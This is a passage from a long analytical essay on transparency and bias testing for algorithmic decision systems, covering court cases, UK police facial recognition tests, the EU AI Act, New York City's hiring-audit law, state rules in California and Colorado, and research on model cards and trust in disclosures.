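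Neither the Canadian tests nor COMPAS had been shown to work for the people in question. The Canadian court found that this broke the law, while the Wisconsin court required only that judges be warned about it. The warning is process information that a defence lawyer can use well, but it is much less useful to a judge. A judge who reads that a score may overstate the risk for Black defendants does not learn by how much, so cannot correct for it. A 2017 note in the *Harvard Law Review* similarly criticised the warnings for giving judges no idea how strong the objections to COMPAS are.

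One of the Wisconsin judges, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The developer had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused it.

### Scores that teachers could not check

The following year, a federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept a secret formula. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS treated the software as a trade secret, and the teachers' union sued.

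The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It also admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available to them. The union's expert, who had far more access than any teacher, could not reproduce them either. In May 2017 the judge ruled that the due process claim could go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correct. He rejected the union's other constitutional claims, including one that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions.

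The district settled that October and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

The two American cases can be reconciled. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis could partly protect himself because his score came from his own answers and his public criminal record, both of which he could check. A Houston teacher's score depended on the test results of pupils across the whole school system, so correcting a mistake in one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores. The Wisconsin judge was also supposed to have independent reasons for the sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job largely because of the score.

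Process information alone would not have solved the teachers' problem. If SAS had published a thorough study showing that its scores were accurate for 95% of teachers, a teacher still would not have known whether she was among the other 5%. She needed someone to be able to recalculate her own score, which is one of the requirements of procedural regularity. However, the judge did not order SAS to disclose its method. In his view, when a public body makes such decisions with a secret method that people cannot check, the remedy is to end the policy and let the method stay secret.

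### Bias tests that only lawyers may see

In the cases so far, the organisation either had not done the test that mattered or would not reveal its method. A newer question is whether people can see a bias test that a company has already done.

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by the American company Workday, and that every employer rejected him. His lawsuit alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants, as Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025) reports. The applicants then asked for Workday's bias tests, including the code, data and results.

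Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused on 29 May 2026. She held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered all three. Three facts mattered, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*: Workday's lawyers had selected the test data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not sent the data to a regulator.

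The applicants argued that privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, not facts, and that code is the work of engineers. Beeler agreed that the code was technical but thought that the choice of data could reveal the lawyers' thinking. Favro notes in *AI Governance* that Beeler also considered the tests relevant. Lin let the ruling stand on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

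Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it tests for bias, and the applicants argued that it could not advertise the tests and then hide them. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and only outside the lawsuit. On this view, a company can disclose that it ran a check and withhold the method, the result and any changes it made in response. It would probably lose that protection if it argued in court that the tests had found no bias.

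One argument for the ruling is that some companies would stop looking for bias if every bad result became evidence for the other side. But the ruling also rewards companies for keeping tests away from regulators. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, calls the decision a roadmap and advises clients to separate tests for legal advice from tests for regulators. A company that followed this advice could run a rigorous test for its lawyers and an easier one for everyone else.

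The applicants could avoid the problem by running their own tests, but they would need records of who applied and the outcomes. Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its customers' records because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers. Some customers the applicants approached had told them to ask Workday.

Beeler did order Workday to hand over certain reports that it files with the government about its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The standard report of this kind counts employees by race, sex and type of job. It does not cover age or rejected applicants, so nobody could use it to calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and a court with a different record of how the tests came about could decide the other way.

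### British police after the Bridges case

The British ruling led to proper tests. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the government's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition systems of the London and South Wales forces. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, reports that NPL found settings at which differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant.

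Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues report that the police rely on this 2023 evaluation to meet their equality duty. Its finding applied at a similarity threshold of 0.6, and lower thresholds introduced racial bias. Oswald and colleagues point out that a difference can cause unfairness even if it is not statistically significant. A high threshold also leaves few false alerts to compare, which makes significance harder to reach.

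The risk of a false alert also depends on the size of the watchlist. London's police now use lists of 10,000 to 17,000 people. At the same threshold, an innocent person whose face the software compares with 15,000 others is about 25 times as likely to trigger a false alert as someone whose face it compares with 600. Anyone reporting a test result therefore needs to give both the threshold and the size of the list.

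Essex Police commissioned a street test of its facial recognition system. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past working police cameras. The system recognised about half of the actors on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups.

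False alerts were rare, but four of the six people wrongly identified were Black, compared with only a quarter of the actors. If every actor had been equally likely to be misidentified, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would have been about 4%. This suggests that the system misidentified Black actors more often, but six mistakes are too few to show how large the difference is.

The force paused its deployments because of the possible bias, and the pause became public in March 2026. By then the force had worked with the software's supplier, sought a further academic assessment and revised its procedures, and it said it was confident it could resume deployments. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) complained that it had warned Essex almost a year earlier about failing to check the software's accuracy, and that the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people in the county.

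The NPL also tested the same technology and found that Black men were the most likely to be correctly matched and white men the least, but the difference was not statistically significant. The NPL can reuse the same pictures for different products. For example, NPL (2026) tested Corsight's software on a set of faces collected in 2022 for a test of NEC's software. Such a test is easier to repeat, but a test on the street reflects the lighting and camera angles that officers work with, so a force that wanted to know about bias would have good reason to do both.

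### What the Thompson case left open

In February 2024, a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Police stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that London's police adopted later that year. They lost in the High Court of Justice on 21 April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*.

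The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The judges found its rules clear enough. Police could use the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be present. South Wales Police had no comparable rules in 2020.

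The court did not rule that the technology is fair, though newspapers could easily read the judgment that way. The claimants did not argue that the force had breached its equality duty, and did not challenge the NPL's methods or conclusions. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) calls this a missed opportunity and notes that the court considered only the written policy, not whether officers followed it. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

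### The box-ticking objection

Critics say duties like these produce paperwork instead of fairer decisions. An organisation can commission a test, file the report, carry on as before, and point to the file when somebody complains. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found something similar among American employers, who responded to civil rights laws by creating equal opportunity policies and offices. Over time, judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

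Edwards and Veale raise a related objection to individual rights, the "transparency fallacy". They argue that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use information about an algorithm, so a right to it may look like a remedy without being one, much like consent to a privacy notice they have not read. The court cases give this some support. Liberty, a national civil liberties organisation, backed Bridges, and Ewert's dispute lasted eighteen years.

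The British equality duty partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on each person reading anything. The police owe it to the whole public, and one claimant can enforce it for everyone. But somebody still has to bring the claim, and nobody did in Thompson's case.

The best evidence for the box-ticking objection comes from another police system, which compares a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and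 the council reversed the change a month later.

The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. But the drop does not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so it is weak evidence of how much useful information the police had given up.

Later tests showed that the bias could be large. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a lower setting, the system wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women.

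Officials had documented their checks on the system. A minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), that the Home Office had commissioned the tests so that forces could assure themselves they were meeting their equality duty. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that the police chiefs' council updated its equality assessments, that training and established practices protect the public from the system's bias, and that the Home Office had asked for an independent inspection. The government has bought a replacement system, which it says has no statistically significant bias.

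The objection is right that once an authority has properly considered the effect on equality, the duty leaves it to decide how much weight to give that effect. An authority that carefully examines a biased system can therefore decide to keep it and still comply. It is doubtful whether the police chiefs' reversal met even that standard. The Court of Appeal said in the Bridges case that authorities must carry out the duty "with rigour, and with an open mind", and complaints about a shortage of leads may not show that the chiefs did so. No court has yet ruled on the reversal.

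Besides imposing the equality duty, British law prohibits indirect discrimination, meaning practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A claimant has to show the disadvantage, which is very hard without test results. By measuring the bias and recording why they tolerated it, the police created much of the evidence such a claimant would need. A duty about process can therefore make a claim about outcomes possible, as completed research might have done for Ewert.

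That works only if the evidence is disclosed. The regulator learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Journalists had to obtain the documents for the public to learn that the police had reversed the safeguard.

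## What laws require to be disclosed and what organisations publish

Several laws now require organisations to disclose information about their systems even if no one sues. What they disclose depends on who receives it. A person refused a loan can demand an explanation of her own case, regulators and business customers get most of the information about how a system was trained, tested and screened, and the public gets a few figures at most.

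### What a refused person can demand

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. CK asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this answer broke EU data protection law. Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information.

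CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert listed the facts about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each fact, and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

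The Vienna court then turned to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different facts about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

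The word "actually" matters because Dun & Bradstreet had described a calculation that made CK look creditworthy, while the phone company had refused CK based on the opposite assessment. If there were two calculations, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the one that led to the refusal.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would expose a company's trade secrets. The court also ruled that a country cannot settle this question in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. A judge could use that list to check whether the company had applied one rule to everyone, even if CK never saw it.

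"Procedure" in this judgment means how the company used CK's data to reach her score, not how it trained or tested its model. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly describes the duty as helping her understand which of her data the company used and how. The lender in the running example would probably satisfy the judgment by telling its refused applicant that it would have accepted her with debts of £9,000, although she would learn nothing about the 80,000 training records or the comparison of men and women. The expert's much longer list contained no test results either.

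The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But if a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant cannot use this right.

### What regulators and business customers receive

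The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes much closer to requiring process information. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. A business that uses the system is called a deployer. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

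| Duty under the Act | What the lender would have to record or supply | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Where the 80,000 loans came from, how staff labelled defaults, what is missing, and how engineers looked for bias | Regulators, through the technical documentation |
| Technical documentation | What the model optimises, the main design choices and reasons for them, the test methods, and dated, signed test reports | Regulators on request |
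| Automatic logs | Events while the system is running | The deployer, and regulators on request |
| Instructions for use | The purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | The deployer |
| Registration | The purpose, with a short description of the inputs and how the system works | The public, except for some police and migration systems |

The documentation requirements cover the target, the objective and the origin of the data, which an outsider needs in order to guess where a model will go wrong. They use the word "datasheets" for descriptions of the training data. They also call for "all test reports", which could mean reports on every version or only on the finished system. Regulators would learn how many attempts the lender made before a model passed only if the lender had to include reports on the versions that failed.

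The deployer gets a shorter version of the documentation. A small lender that buys a credit-scoring model would receive its tested accuracy in the instructions, but not the signed reports behind that figure. From this, the lender may be able to tell that the supplier never tested the model on farmers, but it is unlikely to learn whether the supplier's test was any good.

For credit scoring, the provider normally checks its own compliance. A regulator can ask for the file later, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the lender starts using the system. The Act also requires providers to publish their instructions in the public register, with exceptions for policing and migration, so some test results may eventually become public.

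The Act also gives anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike CK's right, this one applies even where a person made the final decision. But it too concerns the individual decision, and the applicant cannot use it to demand a bias test.

### The delay in Europe

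Hardly any of this is in force for high-risk systems. The duties were to apply to credit scoring and hiring from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks beforehand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up the national bodies meant to assess compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July and lists employment and credit assessment among the postponed uses. The new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

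Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and impose duties on their providers and deployers. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. A refused applicant therefore probably could not invoke the right successfully before December 2027.

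The Act's transitional rules also largely exempt systems already on the market before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly. A lender that installs a model in November 2027 and does not significantly change it may avoid most of the documentation for years. This gives lenders a reason to keep old models, even though test results go out of date quickly.

Some of the amendments to the EU AI Act reduce paperwork. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that they simplify documentation for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that providers must still monitor their systems after sale, but that the European Commission will publish guidance on the monitoring plan, rather than a binding template, by September 2027.

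Another amendment should make better tests possible. A lender can't compare approval rates by ethnicity without knowing applicants' ethnicity, and European law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, though only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. A lender that bought its model can therefore no longer rule out testing it on the grounds that only the supplier may use the data.

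### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties for employers. They must have an independent auditor test the software every year, post a summary of the results on a website, and tell candidates that they will use the software and which characteristics it assesses.

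The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The summary must give these ratios, the number of people in each category, and the source of the data. Of the levels of disclosure, this covers the check and its result, but not what the employer did about the result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require an employer to act on a disparity. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software, although someone might then sue the employer under ordinary discrimination law.

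The ratio can also miss a large disparity in who gets interviewed. If the software only gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Suppose an employer scores 500 men and 500 women, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 50, of whom 40 are men and 10 are women, the interview rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.25, but a summary that follows the rules would still report 0.92.

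*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also do not specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process around it, which leaves that choice to the auditor. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same product, so one employer's summary may mostly describe people who applied elsewhere. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data and the range of people covered among the law's weak points. Their company sells audit software, so they have seen many such audits but also have a commercial interest in more demanding ones.

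### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules. The first, from its Civil Rights Council, has applied to employers since October 2025. If a rejected applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded. This set of rules does not require anyone to test for bias or publish anything, but employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years.

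This list matches the levels of disclosure closely. An employer that only says it tested for bias gains little, because the quality and results of the test count too. The list also gives companies a reason to bring tests into court that they might otherwise keep with their lawyers, as Workday did. But a company with bad results may still prefer to claim that they are confidential legal advice and defend itself in some other way.

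The second set of rules comes from the state's privacy agency. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in major decisions must tell people beforehand what the technology is for and how it works. People can then ask how it used their information in their own case. This right resembles the one in the Austrian case and also leaves out the bias tests. The underlying privacy law exempts information that banks and lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, so the rules will not help many people who are refused loans.

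PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of rules for California employers. Colorado, by contrast, has scaled back its rules. Its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, assess the systems' effects every year, and publish a statement on how they managed the risks. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, about six weeks before the law was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that Morrison Foerster (2026) calls a last-minute overhaul.

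The replacement applies to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance when automated technology materially influences them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, that technology includes anything that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking or recommendation about a person. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) lists the main duties. Developers must document what their systems are for. Businesses must notify people before a decision and explain an unfavourable one within 30 days, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People can also correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that many industries likely to use such technology are exempt, and that only the state's attorney general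 can enforce the law.

Colorado has therefore replaced a law about the process with one mostly about the individual decision. A refused applicant will probably find the new notice more useful than an annual assessment she would never have read. But businesses no longer have to look for disparities that can't be seen in a single refusal, and the applicant can't look for them herself.

Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The state published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney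 general's office had kept the January date and offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust.

### A search for New York's audits

Lucas Wright and colleagues checked what employers were publishing a few months after New York's law took effect (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the employer's website and its pages on two job sites for an audit summary and a notice to candidates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

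| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that an employer sends only to applicants.

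Even trained students struggled to find the documents. When they found no audit, they had typically clicked through about 19 pages. Some employers had put the documents in the small print at the foot of a page, and others had put them among answers to common questions. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

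Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.80. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups. They cannot tell why, since the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

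Employers had also left out a fifth of the ratios because each covered a group that made up less than 2% of the people in the data. The city's rules allow this because ratios for such small groups are unreliable. But the omitted groups were mostly Indigenous people, who therefore learn very little from the required disclosures about how the software treats them. Publishing the counts with a warning would be better.

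### Why a missing notice is hard to interpret

The study does not show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition.

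Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight and gives an interview and a written test 30% each. The other gives the score 33%, the interview 33% and the written test 34%. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the score matters nearly as much to the second. Applicants could not tell from outside which employer needs the audit.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit or notice from an employer cannot tell whether it has broken the law. The employer may not use such software, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law does not apply to it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden a bad audit. It may also have emailed its notice to applicants or posted the documents somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers'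 questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The study does not establish how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so the compliance rate is unknown. The 18 that posted audits would represent 90% compliance if 20 employers used covered software, but 9% if 200 did.

With a small change to the law, the city could make an employer's silence much more informative. It could require every employer above a certain size to file a short public statement that names its hiring software or declares that it uses none. An employer that thinks its software falls outside the law would have to say why. Filing would take honest employers very little effort, while an employer that filed nothing would clearly be breaking the law, and one that filed a false statement could be penalised.

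### What the enforcers checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. Relying on complaints works poorly for this kind of law because applicants rarely know whether software has scored them. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective".

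The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline by calling it with questions about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had received very few complaints, but because the hotline worked so poorly, the low number is weak evidence that employers were complying.

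The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department has not confirmed them. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review revealed little about employers that had published nothing, where any serious evasion would be.

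The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its complaint handling and consult the city's technical experts, but declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. These refusals matter more than the acceptances, because better complaint handling will not help much if applicants do not know they have something to complain about.

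Enforcement may be getting tougher. The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since early 2026, along with more money and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients dated 17 November, names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their hiring software. The city's own record is not much better than private employers'. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit in August found that the city was relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

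### What developers publish voluntarily

Outside these laws, much of the available process information comes from developers who choose to publish it. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, but those that did accounted for about nine-tenths of all downloads.

The researchers checked which sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards described the training, but only 17% described the model's limitations and 15% its evaluation. This may be partly because common training software writes its settings into the card automatically, whereas a developer has to run a test before describing it. Someone choosing a model from these cards would usually learn how it was trained but not how well it worked.

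The researchers also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models whose cards were poor or missing, and downloads of those models then rose somewhat. This suggests that users value documentation, although the researchers chose which models to document and other things may have affected the models' popularity.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, gives each of the largest developers up to 100 points for disclosing specific facts about how it built, tested and distributed its main model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. The researchers had added companies and made the questions harder, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.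 As in earlier editions, companies disclosed especially little about their training data and the computing power they used.

These scores measure whether a company discloses information, not whether the information is true or reflects well on the company. A company that describes a weak test in detail can outscore one that keeps a thorough test secret. This is reasonable for a transparency index, but it means a high score doesn't show a buyer that a system is safe.

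Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers that release general-purpose models in the EU, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. For models released before then, they have until August 2027. The summary describes the main sources in general terms, so it might show that a model was trained on a particular collection of web pages, but not whether the model treats applicants' letters fairly.

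### Why companies stay silent

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that buyers will assume the worst of a seller that hides information it is known to have, so nearly every seller can be expected to disclose. Suppose there are 20 employers, five each with impact ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and applicants know that all 20 have had audits. If nobody publishes, applicants assume each employer has the average ratio, 0.80. The employers with 0.95 and 0.85 then publish to show that they are better than that. Applicants now assume an average of 0.70 for the rest, so the employers with 0.75 publish too. Applicants can then work out that the remaining five have 0.65.

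The argument fails when employers can have an innocent reason for not publishing, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there are also 80 employers that use no software, and applicants regard each of them as equivalent to one with a ratio of 0.90. If nobody publishes, the average is now 0.88, so only the employers with 0.95 gain by publishing. After they publish, the average for the rest is still nearly 0.88, so an employer with 0.85 looks better if it doesn't publish. Only five of the 20 audits are published, all with ratios of 0.95.

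The published audits in New York look rather like this example, in that there are few of them and their ratios are good. That pattern would be expected if employers there were hiding bad results, but it does not prove that they are. The example also assumes that applicants look for audits and draw conclusions when they find none. If hardly anyone can find the documents, even an employer with a ratio of 0.95 gains little by publishing.

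Companies also have a legal reason not to publish their results, because a ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case. Penalties under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that breaking the disclosure law is safer than complying with it, especially when the city has checked so few companies. Not testing at all can be safer still, since the company then has no bad result to hide.

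Lawmakers could bar the use of published audits as evidence in court. More employers would probably publish their audits, but applicants with a good claim would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule seems better, such as one that protects an employer that publishes a bad result and corrects the problem within a fixed period. California's rule on testing already offers some of this protection, because a court can give an employer credit for responding well to its test results.

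Companies usually justify secrecy by the risks of gaming and copying. Cofone and Strandburg warn that such claims can be self-serving. They count strategic behaviour as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and gets people results they do not deserve. A loan applicant who learns that debts matter and pays some off is not gaming the system, because she has become a better risk, as the lender should want.

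They also argue that disclosure can be partial, because applicants, competitors and the public want different information, and that companies should not decide for themselves what to disclose. A lender may have good reason to keep its model's weights from rivals, but trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold its bias test from a regulator.

A disclosure duty can also lead organisations to stop using the systems it covers, leaving them nothing to disclose. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. The change may have protected applicants from a biased tool or returned them to biased interviewers whom nobody audits. Finding out which would require an audit of the tool and a similar study of the interviewers.

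## How affected people respond to process information

If the refused applicant reads her lender's test report, she may understand it and change her opinion of the model, or she may understand very little and feel reassured because the lender published something. Researchers have mostly asked people how much they trust a system, or how fair they think it is, after reading about it. An average of those ratings cannot distinguish people who understood what they read from people who were reassured by its publication.

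### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when it depends on how good the system is. A good disclosure should therefore raise trust in a sound model and lower it in a bad one. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to judge either a sound model or a biased one, and vary what each person reads about it. Participants rate their trust from 1 to 7, with these invented results.

| What people read | Sound model | Biased model | Average |
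|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| "We test for bias" | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Test results for each group | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The bare assurance raises trust the most, but by the same amount for both models. Only the people who read the test results can tell the models apart, although the results lower average trust. Researchers who tested only the sound model would conclude that the assurance works best.

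To detect warranted trust, an experiment needs a good system, a bad system and a comparison group that reads no disclosure, and few experiments have all three. The key measure is how much a disclosure widens the gap between the two systems' ratings. Here, the test results widen it by 1.6 points and the assurance doesn't widen it at all.

### When the result matters more than the bias

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied people who thought a real decision was at stake. They recruited 590 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 579. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which often leads to better-paid tasks. They submitted their worker IDs and were told that they had passed or failed. The researchers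 explained afterwards that the results were random.

Most of what the workers were told about the algorithm was process information. Before getting a result, each worker read a table of the algorithm's error rates and had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly. Some saw nearly equal rates, such as 6.4% for men and 6.3% for women. Others saw 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with similarly large gaps by race. The researchers also varied who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, whether staff reviewed its decisions, and whether the organisation published details about it.

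The workers then rated the algorithm's fairness from 1 to 7. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points, and seeing the biased error rates lowered it by 0.40. For workers who had expected to pass, the researchers' statistical model gives these ratings:

| | Similar error rates | Biased error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

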